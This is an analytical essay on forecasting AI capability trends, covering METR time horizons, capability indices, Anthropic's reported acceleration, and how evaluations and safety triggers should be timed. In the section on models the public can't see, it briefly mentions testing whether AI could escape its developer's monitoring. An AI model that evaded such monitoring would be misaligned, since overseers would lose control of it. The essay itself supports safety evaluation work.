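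It is useful to check several measures because any one of them can depart from its trend for reasons unrelated to the pace of progress. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites AI companies' revenue, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, total revenue grew faster without either company needing to speed up.

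### Building a capability index

Time horizons depend on one organization's tasks and its estimates of how long people need for them. A capability index offers a partly separate check. Ho and colleagues' method, which underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, applies the logistic formula to all the models and benchmarks together:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here C_m is the ability of model m, and D_b and α_b are the difficulty and steepness of benchmark b. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The steepness is high if a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because a model that can do one can do most of the others.

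A steep benchmark can make ordinary progress look like a leap. If a model's ability goes from 0.3 below a benchmark's difficulty to 0.3 above it, the score rises from 35% to 65% on a benchmark with a steepness of 2, but from 5% to 95% on one with a steepness of 10. The gain in ability is the same in both cases and takes about 13 months at the average rate that Ho and colleagues found.

The method can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect the tests. In an invented example, two benchmarks both have a steepness of 2, and the easier one's difficulty is set to 0. An old model scores 73% on the easy benchmark, which puts its ability at 0.5. A newer model scores 95% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one, so its ability is 1.5 and the hard benchmark's difficulty is 2. If the latest model scores 73% on the hard benchmark, its ability is 2.5, which is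 2 units above the old model's even though their scores are the same.

Nobody knows the difficulties or steepnesses in advance. Ho and colleagues' software estimated them from 1,324 scores, along with the models' abilities. It searched for one ability for each model and two values for each benchmark, 255 numbers in all, that brought the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would stretching the scale and reducing every steepness to match. The researchers therefore fixed the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older common-sense test, at 0 and its steepness at 1.

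The index has several advantages over time horizons. It needs no human timings, it can use results others have published, and it can keep tracking progress after a benchmark saturates if enough models have also been tested on a harder one. It also covers more kinds of work than METR's software tasks.

It loses the everyday meaning of a time horizon. GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65 and o3 has 2.51, and few people would know what to make of the difference. Ho and colleagues found that the index predicts METR's results fairly well, with a correlation that explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Their conversion, in minutes, is

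time horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58).

For GPT-5, this conversion gives about three hours, while METR first measured 2 hours 17 minutes. Conversions become less reliable for models beyond the range of the original data, and Naam's comparison with company data is partly a criticism of using them for such models.

A single number also hides differences between skills. Claude models do better than the index predicts on programming and worse on a benchmark that uses images. The choice of benchmarks affects the result too, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves makes it count twice. Near-zero scores also tend to make the hardest benchmarks look harder than they are.

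*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) suggests that an index may be biased toward straight lines, because researchers design new benchmarks in response to what models can do and companies train models in response to benchmarks. This could make trend breaks harder to detect, but nobody seems to have measured how large the effect is.

### The o3 result in April 2025

After METR published its seven-month doubling trend, OpenAI's o3 was the first model to stand out from it. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the trend predicted a time horizon of about 70 minutes for o3. METR measured 92 minutes, which put o3 nearly three months ahead of the trend.

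Some forecasters advised waiting for the next few releases before concluding anything. One skeptic was suspicious that the trend line closely fit every model from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet but not o3, the next model to set a record, though the skeptic granted that this might be a coincidence. The line might have fit the old models too closely to predict new ones.

Later results make it possible to check this. The table shows how many months each record was ahead of a trend that starts at Claude 3.7 Sonnet and doubles every seven months. For Opus 4.6, it uses METR's first estimate, 14.5 hours.

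| Model | Gap on the original suite | Gap on the January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3 months | 5 months |
| GPT-5 | 3 months | 7 months |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 1 month | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 months | 8 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 16 months |

If o3 had been the start of a faster trend, the gap should have kept growing. On the original suite, it did not grow until Opus 4.5, in late November 2025. GPT-5 was about as far ahead as o3, as one would expect after a one-time jump, and Codex-Max had lost most of the lead. On the January suite, the gap grew throughout. An error in measuring Claude 3.7 Sonnet would shift every gap in a column by the same amount, so it can't explain the growth.

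Waiting for more releases was good advice, but a clear answer took about ten months and came partly from better tasks. The capability index gave an earlier indication. Ho and colleagues date the break to April 2024, a year before o3, so the speed-up had probably begun well before any single model on METR's chart made it noticeable.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. It withheld the model from the public because of its cybersecurity abilities, but gave it to partners who would use it to secure their software. On AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Mythos Preview scored well above the straight line that earlier Claude models had followed. AECI includes unpublished benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of the public index.

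*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports two estimates from Anthropic of how much faster progress had become. They differ only in where the trend line bends.

| Break placed at | Slope before | Slope after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 points a year | 28.8 points a year | 1.86 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 points a year | 67.4 points a year | 4.28 times |

With the break at Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview is the only later record, so the calculation treats the entire jump as two months of steady growth. The slope depends just as much on the release date. The essay estimates the jump from Anthropic's chart at roughly 8 points, which over two months is a rate of 48 points a year. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the rate would have been 24. Neither rate would mean much if the jump was a one-time increase rather than steady growth.

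There was good reason to suspect a jump above the trend, because Mythos Preview is larger than the Opus models. *Claude Mythos #3* argues that a larger model should be expected to land above a trend made up of smaller ones. On this view, the model was not a trend break for its size, but Anthropic's new ability to train models that large effectively was. Anthropic said it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified to human research, not AI assistance, but could not publish the details.

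Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, fits a one-time step. By Anthropic's figures, it was about 1 point above the old AECI line, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. At the old pace, those gaps equal roughly one month and five months of progress. But Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, so it could not show whether the frontier had a new slope. It also arrived too soon to have benefited much from Mythos Preview's help with research.

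*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also converted the jump to a time horizon, estimating about 87 hours for Mythos Preview. If the new pace lasted, the time horizon would double every month and exceed five working years by the end of 2026. The author stressed that this was unlikely and that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. METR's results for November put the time horizon of public models at around a working week, which suggests that the caution was justified.

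### Three views of the same model

Ramez Naam argued that Mythos Preview was not an acceleration for the industry. He converted Anthropic's scores to the public index and found that earlier Claude models had been well behind OpenAI's models, while Mythos Preview was narrowly ahead. *Claude Mythos #3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether this comparison means anything. There is some reason for doubt, since at least one of the older scores on Naam's chart did not match the public one. *Claude Mythos #3* accepts the comparison but still considers earlier Claude models the right baseline for a Claude model, because Mythos Preview probably has the same relative weaknesses that held their scores down.

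Greenblatt objected in more detail to the estimate by Anthropic's technical staff, in an informal poll with 130 responses, that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he called a speed-up of that size very unlikely and guessed that the real figure was about 1.55 times. He wrote that if he came to believe the higher figure, he would expect AI research to be automated much sooner.

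Mythos Preview made a large jump in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known software vulnerability. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

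Many people had thought the two models were equal. According to Epoch AI, this was because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one partners received in April, and because several of the benchmarks were nearly saturated. New, harder benchmarks showed the difference.

Epoch AI was less sure about Mythos Preview's ability to find unknown weaknesses. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organizations were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, so the rise may reflect more searching as well as better models. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, got only one minor finding from Mythos Preview.

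Naam's conclusion, Greenblatt's doubts about productivity and Epoch AI's finding can all be correct, because they concern different things. Suppose the industry's best model scores 155, the best Claude model scores 150, and both trends rise by 15 points a year. Two months later, a new Claude model scores 158. The Claude trend predicted 152.5, so the model is more than four months ahead of it. The industry trend predicted 157.5, so the model is less than two weeks ahead of it. The same model could be much further ahead in one skill if the company's gains were concentrated there. None of these scores measure how much the model helps researchers, because the work that produced them was done before the model existed.

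### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By the autumn, Anthropic had more models to judge by, including some it had not released. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic and published its assessment on November 5, 2026.

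METR estimates that progress on AECI has sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. More broadly, METR estimates that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with 1.3 to 3 times also plausible.

The unreleased models help distinguish a one-time jump from a change in slope. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace. That argument is hard to defend when the internal models are included, and including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. When dprkay redrew METR's chart to allow for both a jump and a change in slope at Mythos Preview, progress after the jump was still 1.63 times as fast as before. Starting the change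 ten weeks later, to give Anthropic time to use the model in its research, gave 1.69. Both estimates rely on few models with large error bars, and dprkay acknowledged that the bend could still be noise.

The evidence for a speed-up across the industry is weaker. When METR included models from all developers, it found an acceleration of only 1.4 times. METR suggested that the figures for Anthropic's earlier models might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

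A LessWrong user offered another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. Anthropic may have obtained the large gains from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. On the public index, OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once and led the industry afterward, so the frontier did not become four times as fast.

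This explanation fits the public time horizons fairly well, since the latest doubling time from Kinniment and colleagues is close to the pace of 2025. But it does not easily account for METR's view that AI is now causing most of Anthropic's speed-up, and METR had seen evidence that outsiders have not.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. AI systems could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement.

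Outsiders can check whether such a speed-up is plausible by estimating how much faster researchers would have to work. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, notes that better algorithms are only one source of progress. Doubling overall progress through algorithms alone would therefore require them to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labor and computing power matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so she estimates that researchers would have to work roughly ten times as fast as they do today.

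Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 12 times in informal polls, which is close to Cotra's figure. METR gave these polls little weight because people answered them without much thought. Estimates also differ on how much a productivity gain speeds up overall progress. In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the fourfold gain its staff reported, while Greenblatt calculated that a fourfold gain alone would make progress 1.75 times as fast. The polls therefore support METR's estimate only if something like Cotra's or Greenblatt's calculation is right.

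### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information from the assessment. METR reports that the company said its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers." According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also canceled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

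Readers can see the AECI chart and argue about where it bends, as dprkay did, but they cannot check METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speed-up to AI. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal, because the redactions cover most of its best evidence.

The dispute has practical consequences because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration," which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In an early November filing, Anthropic wrote that it might be about to meet the threshold, and Cotra reads METR's report as showing that it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it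 plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The estimate of acceleration ranges from 1.3 to 3, so the choice of historical period for comparison could decide whether Anthropic has met a threshold of 2.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario, moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone, or about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). They put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

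Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was below 4% even in the group's most aggressive model-based forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, who held that forecast, had put a 50% chance on a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029, meaning roughly AI that a company would prefer to the best human researchers working without AI. After the update, all the authors thought such a system would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

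The authors tried several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's existing model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

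The last method gives later dates if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because this rules out many of the fastest runs, which had an implausible recent past. The group published quickly and warned that the modeling might contain errors, but doubted that any errors would change the main conclusions.

A large revision was reasonable for people who had considered this result so unlikely. They were also responding to a year of Anthropic's models, not just one release. But most of the methods depend on evidence from inside Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The speed-up due to AI would be much smaller if nostalgebraist's explanation is right or if METR's guess of 80% is too high. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The dates in the table are best read as assuming METR is right,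 and the authors' overall forecasts should also allow for the chance that it is wrong.

### When to refit the trend

Forecasters can decide in advance when to refit the trend. A workable rule is to refit when two records in a row, at least two months apart, land above the old trend's 80% interval and a measure based on different tasks also shows a speed-up. If the trend hasn't changed, each record has about a 10% chance of landing that high, so two in a row would have about a 1% chance if they were independent. The real chance is higher because errors in the task suite affect both models, so the rule also requires a separate measure.

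The forecaster should take the break date from an event they named beforehand, such as the release of the first reasoning models, or from the other measure. If the date can only come from the same results, the forecaster should try several dates and report the whole range of slopes, as Anthropic partly did for Mythos Preview.

For the seven-month trend with noise of half a doubling, the rule requires records about four and a half months ahead. On the original suite, o3, GPT-5 and Codex-Max all fell short, but Opus 4.5 passed. Opus 4.6 passed on the January suite, and the capability index had already shown a break in 2024. The rule would therefore have required a new trend line in February 2026. If METR had used the January suite from the start, o3 and GPT-5 would have been enough to require one in August 2025. The rule benefits from hindsight, since it is easy to design a rule that handles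 known cases well.

Mythos Preview alone would not have justified refitting the trend. By November, the evidence supported a steeper line for Anthropic's models on AECI, although much of the confirming evidence is redacted. It did not yet support doubling the slope for the whole industry, because progress across all developers had sped up by a factor of 1.4 and public time horizons had changed little.

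Refitting a trend too early can cause as large a forecast error as refitting it too late. Suppose horizons have been doubling every four months and a few results suggest a doubling time of two months. Over a year, the slower pace multiplies the horizon by 8 and the faster one by 64. A forecaster who picks the wrong pace will therefore be off by a factor of eight after a year, with a forecast that is too long if they wrongly switched to the faster pace and too short if they wrongly kept the slower one.

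In practice, recognizing a trend break too late has been an easier mistake to keep making than declaring one too early. In January 2026, 21 months after the break in Ho and colleagues' index, Cotra still based her forecast mostly on the old pace. A forecaster can dismiss each high result as an outlier, and each time the reason may sound reasonable.

While the evidence is unclear, it is safer to keep both slopes and give each a probability. With a 70% chance of doubling every four months and a 30% chance of doubling every two, the average is 3.9 doublings in a year, or growth of about 15 times. That central forecast would be nearly twice the actual growth if the pace had not changed, and about a quarter of it if the pace had changed. The published range should still run from below 8 times to above 64, and the probabilities should change as each new model comes out.

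## Planning evaluations from trend forecasts

A difficult test for AI models can take most of a year to prepare. Its developers have to decide at the start how hard to make it for models that nobody has trained yet, and that decision depends heavily on the doubling time they assume. If the assumed doubling time is too long, the test may be nearly useless by the time it is ready.

### Choosing the levels that matter

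A test is worth preparing only if some result would change what a developer, regulator or customer does, so planners should start from those decisions. Some companies do this for the gravest risks, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. In their frontier AI safety frameworks, they name in advance the capabilities that would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

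A level like that isn't a benchmark score, so no trend line can show when models will reach it. The Forum describes a more direct test, in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, with and without the model, and researchers measure how much the model raises their success rate. These trials are slow, and trend forecasts are mostly useful for scheduling them. The planner picks a cheap benchmark of a related skill, decides what score would justify running the trial, and forecasts when models will reach that score. It should be on the low side, since nobody knows how well the benchmark predicts the trial's result until someone has run both.

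Some skills have no usable trend. METR's November 2026 update included tasks that call for judgment, and models did poorly on them. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative tests but said much more work was needed. Because a planner can't calculate when models will acquire these skills, it is safer to have even a rough test ready now and run it on every important model.

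### How Time Horizon 1.1 ran out

METR's task suite Time Horizon 1.1 fell behind new models in a little over three months. METR (2026) published the suite on January 29, noting that the intervals were still very wide and that more long tasks were on the way. On May 8, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

A forecaster could have predicted this in November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 5 hours. Reaching the 16-hour limit from there takes log₂(16/5), or about 1.7, doublings. That is 12 months if the time horizon doubles every seven months, 7 months if it doubles every four, and 6 months if it doubles every 3.6. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, reached the limit in about four and a half months. The table also shows when work on a replacement would have had to begin if building one takes nine months.

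| Doubling time | Suite reaches its limit | Latest start for a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | November 2026 | February 2026 |
| 4 months | June 2026 | September 2025 |
| 3.6 months | May 2026 | August 2025 |
| What happened | April 2026 | July 2025 |

Nine months is a realistic time for building a suite. METR released its first three suites at ten-month intervals, although its staff had other work as well. So at either of the faster paces, a planner who first did this calculation in November 2025 was already two or three months late.

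The limit had looked generous in March 2025, when the frontier time horizon was about 1 hour and would have to double four times to exceed a suite that was reliable up to 16 hours. At the seven-month doubling time METR had just published, that would have taken until mid-2027, but the frontier reached 16 hours in a little over 13 months.

METR spent part of the intervening time improving estimates for existing models when it needed longer tasks to measure future ones. The January expansion made those estimates more precise, but the longest tasks still took people only about 30 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes the expanded suite as "nearly saturated". In March, METR noted that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis.

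The replacement arrived on November 20, six and a half months after the warning. Until then, decisions about models had to rely on other evidence, as some already had before the warning. For example, Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on material outsiders can't see, including the company's own AI research tests, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model but wrote that the company's process was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for a stronger model.

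### How hard the hardest tasks must be

A new suite has to be hard enough for the models that exist at the end of its useful life. If H₀ is today's frontier horizon, b the months needed for building, s the months the suite must serve and d the doubling time, it has to give reliable results up to

H₀ × 2^((b + s)/d).

If a suite takes nine months to build and is used for six, the exponent is 15/d. The table starts from a frontier of 40 hours, roughly the working week reported in November 2026. Time Horizon 1.1 became unreliable once models reached about half the length of its longest tasks, so the last column doubles the reliable limit.

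| Doubling time | Multiple of today's frontier | Reliable up to | Longest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 4.4 | 180 hours | 9 working weeks |
| 4 months | 13 | 540 hours | 27 working weeks |
| 3.6 months | 18 | 720 hours | 36 working weeks |

The results for the two faster paces are fairly similar. If a planner still assumes a doubling time of seven months but the actual one is 3.6 months, the suite would reach its limit in less than eight months, about a month before it is finished.

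At the 3.6-month pace, each month saved in building an evaluation makes the required tasks 18% shorter. Cutting the building time from nine months to four lowers the multiple from 18 to 7. A team might therefore do better to add a few long tasks every couple of months than to publish a large new suite once a year, although frequent changes make it harder to compare old and new results.

The suite also needs easier tasks. Researchers can fit METR's curve only if a model succeeds at some tasks and fails at others, so they could not use a suite of only 700-hour tasks to measure current models.

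The formula assumes that difficulty rises steadily with task length, which Fithian found to be untrue between 2 and 30 minutes. A similar flat stretch could exist among very long tasks. A suite that seems hard enough based on its task lengths could also saturate early if long projects are mostly bundles of shorter ones, as Cotra suspects. She mentions a colleague's proposal to measure difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. A project that 50 people could finish in a week would then count as a one-week task, however many hours they worked in total. Before paying for many long tasks, a planner can check for this problem by making a few and testing whether current models do worse on them than on tasks half as long.

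A capability index can help evaluators choose a benchmark's difficulty without measuring how long tasks take people. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an explanation of the method that Anthropic used when it assessed Mythos Preview, notes that the index places models and benchmarks on the same scale, which shows which benchmarks are already too easy for a model. The scale also shows roughly how long a benchmark will stay useful. In the logistic formula behind the index, a score rises from 10% to 90% as capability grows by 2 ln 9/α, or about 4.4/α, where α is the benchmark's steepness. At the average pace that Ho and colleagues found, 0.55 units a year, a benchmark with a steepness of 10 stays in that range for less than ten months, and one with a steepness of 2 for about four years. Doubling the pace would halve both periods.

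A test with low steepness lasts longer but separates two similar models less well than a steep one aimed at their level. A wide range of difficulty is usually the better choice for a planner who is unsure about the doubling time.

### What long tasks cost

Timing people is the most expensive part of preparing a long task. When METR timed people on its original tasks, only about half of the attempts succeeded. If that rate holds and each task needs three successful timings, people have to attempt each task about six times. The table shows the resulting cost for 20 tasks, assuming that each hour costs $100 and that failed attempts take as long as successful ones.

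| Average task | Hours of human work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 960 | $96,000 |
| 40 hours | 4,800 | $480,000 |
| 160 hours | 19,200 | $1.9 million |
| 700 hours | 84,000 | $8.4 million |

METR's original timings took about 2,500 hours in all. Twenty tasks of 700 hours would take more than 30 times as much work, or 42 working years.

Time and recruitment are difficulties as well as money. Someone working full time needs more than four months to finish a 700-hour task, so a nine-month schedule barely leaves time to repeat a failed attempt. Few skilled professionals want to spend four months on an artificial project, and those who agree may not be typical.

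People are also becoming less willing to work without AI. In METR's follow-up study of how much AI speeds up programmers, some programmers refused to take part or held back particular tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work. METR's *Progress Report* says this made the study's method unreliable. People who complete benchmark tasks to provide human times have the same reason to use AI, and if they do, their times no longer measure unaided human work.

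Scoring also gets harder as tasks get longer. Automatic checks suit small, well-defined problems but can miss faults in large pieces of software. METR (2025) reports that when it ran an AI agent on a small set of real programming jobs, the code often passed all the test cases but very rarely passed manual review. Carefully reviewing one run of a month-long task could take an expert days, and METR usually does six runs per task.

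Most builders will therefore have to estimate the human times for their longest tasks, as METR did for 26 of the 31 longest in Time Horizon 1.1. Estimates are acceptable for learning whether a model can do such work at all, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether it is just above or below a threshold stated in hours. A sensible compromise is to measure human times for a few long tasks and use them to check the estimates for the rest.

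### Planning for the early end of the forecast

A test that is ready too early wastes some money, and its contents have more time to leak into training data. If the test is ready too late, a company may release a dangerous model, or use it internally, without knowing what it can do. These harms are unequal, so the planner shouldn't aim for the central date in the forecast.

How much earlier to aim follows from the ratio of the costs. Let F be the probability that models reach the level before the test is ready. Postponing the test by a day adds a day of lateness with probability F and saves a day of earliness with probability 1 − F. The best date is where the two balance:

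F × cost of a late day = (1 − F) × cost of an early day,

which gives

F = early cost ÷ (early cost + late cost).

If being a day late does as much harm as being a day early, F is 50% and the central date is the right choice. If being a day late does nine times as much harm, F is 10%, which is the early end of an 80% prediction interval.

For example, a planner might want a test ready for models with a time horizon of 160 hours, about a working month, which is two doublings from 40 hours. At the current pace, the central estimate is that models will reach this horizon in a little over 7 months. The 80% range for the doubling time, based on the four frontier models of 2025, is 2.9 to 6.2 months, so the range for reaching 160 hours is about 6 to 12 months. A test that takes nine months to build would be ready after the central date and three months after the early one.

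A planner in that position can build the test in stages, starting with the hardest tasks, and use rough estimates of how long the tasks take people until proper estimates are available. If the model arrives at month 6, a crude test ready at month 5 is more useful than an excellent one ready at month 9. The six-month figure doesn't account for variation between models, so an unusually strong one could arrive sooner.

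### Models the public can't see

Forecasters usually fit trend lines to public releases, but companies have stronger models internally. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic published scores for three unreleased models on AECI, its internal capability index. The scores in the table come from an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Month | Internal model | Public Claude model | Gap |
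|---|---|---|---|
| August | 175.8 | 174.6 (Fable 5.1) | 1.2 |
| September | 181.8 | 177.4 (Opus 5.5) | 4.4 |
| November | 186.3 | 179.4 (Fable 5.2) | 6.9 |

dprkay used a recent trend of 29 points a year to convert such gaps into time. By that measure, Anthropic's internal lead grew from about two weeks in August to almost three months in November. At the older pace of 15.5 points a year, the November gap would be more than five months. Three data points don't establish that the lead is still growing, and Anthropic's decision to hold back new frontier models while it improves its misuse filters would widen it without any change in the pace of research.

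The September model already scored higher than Fable 5.2, which was still the strongest public Claude model in early December. A test timed for the public release of a model at that level would have come at least two months after a model first reached it. Tests for misuse by customers should be timed to public releases, but tests of whether AI can speed up AI research or escape its developer's monitoring have to be ready for the internal model.

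The planner can add the internal lead to the design formula. A three-month lead raises the total from 15 months to 18, and at a doubling time of 3.6 months, the multiple rises from 18 to 32.

Outsiders can use such tests only if companies give them access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced a plan to embed evaluators from several independent organizations in the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI has made a similar commitment. Until that access is routine, outsiders have to forecast when an internal model reaches a given level.

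### How often to test

The faster the trend, the more a model can improve between two tests. The table shows by how much the frontier time horizon grows.

| Time between tests | 7-month doubling | 4-month doubling | 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 3.2 times |

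At the current pace, testing every three months allows about as much growth between tests as testing every six months did at the old pace. Monthly time-horizon measurements would add little, because METR's estimates can easily be off by more than 20% and each measurement takes one to two weeks. A better rule is to test every new internal model that seems stronger than the last, and to test at least every three months even if there is no new model, since companies can improve an existing model's tools and instructions.

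Companies' early safety frameworks tied testing to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests at every fourfold increase and added a sixfold safety buffer. Because the buffer was larger than the testing interval, a model could not cross the whole buffer between tests. All three companies have since rewritten these documents, so the figures are examples of how to set an interval rather than current rules.

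The principle behind Anthropic's old buffer still holds, but compute has become a weaker guide to capability. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define frontier models by a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that set records. Since June, Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10²⁵, which would work for a while but would eventually have the same problem.

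Plans also have to allow time for testing. As an experiment, Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes 60 to 90 days for a future law (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Fourteen days is just enough for one time-horizon evaluation if nothing goes wrong, and METR says its runs often need restarts. It leaves no time to investigate a surprising result or run a trial with human participants. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow both.

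### Setting a trigger

A warning level has to be well below the level that would be dangerous, because models keep improving while people test, discuss and respond. If T is the total delay in months and k allows for measurement error,

warning level = danger level ÷ (k × 2^(T/d)).

For example, a company might decide that it needs stronger safeguards before a model reaches a horizon of 1,000 hours. It tests every three months, takes half a month to do the measurement, and needs two months to put the safeguards in place, so T is 5.5 months. METR's estimates can be too low by a factor of two, so k is 2. The company should act when the measured horizon reaches about 170 hours if the doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 290 hours if it is seven months.

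If safeguards took six months instead of two, the warning level would drop to about 80 hours. Preparing safeguards in advance can therefore help as much as improving the tests.

METR used a similar margin in its assessments of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. To determine whether OpenAI could safely continue developing models for some months, it had to judge models that did not exist yet. For Codex-Max, METR extended its trend "aggressively" over the next six months and concluded that further development would pose low risk from the threats it studied if trends held. Its upper limit of 13.5 hours for April 2026 allowed for 2.3 doublings in about five months. That is roughly one every two months, nearly twice as fast as the recent trend.

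This is a good way to build a margin because readers can see the assumption and check it later. It still depends on the company behaving as it has described. METR read the model's reasoning and also relied on OpenAI's statements about the model's training and expected capabilities. The method suits only models far from the danger level. After GPT-5, METR wrote that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work. At today's pace, a six-month margin requires showing that a model with more than three times the present horizon would be safe.

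Some triggers depend on how fast capabilities improve rather than on how capable a model is. Anthropic's policy, for example, sets a threshold at twice the earlier pace of progress. Testers need results from several models to estimate a rate, so this kind of trigger may be met months after the change it is meant to detect. It works best alongside a trigger based on the latest model's capability.

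### Anthropic's December 2026 proposal

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of trigger in November 2026. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. He suggested that companies agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a stated milestone.

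Loss has advantages for planning because it reflects many skills at once and does not saturate the way a benchmark does. Developers can also measure it before they start reinforcement learning, so testers could get a warning before the model is finished.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that loss alone is a poor limit. His main evidence is that models with nearly the same loss can differ greatly in ability. The table shows OpenAI's loss figures with Anthropic's AECI scores, as 凤凰网 reports them.

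| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

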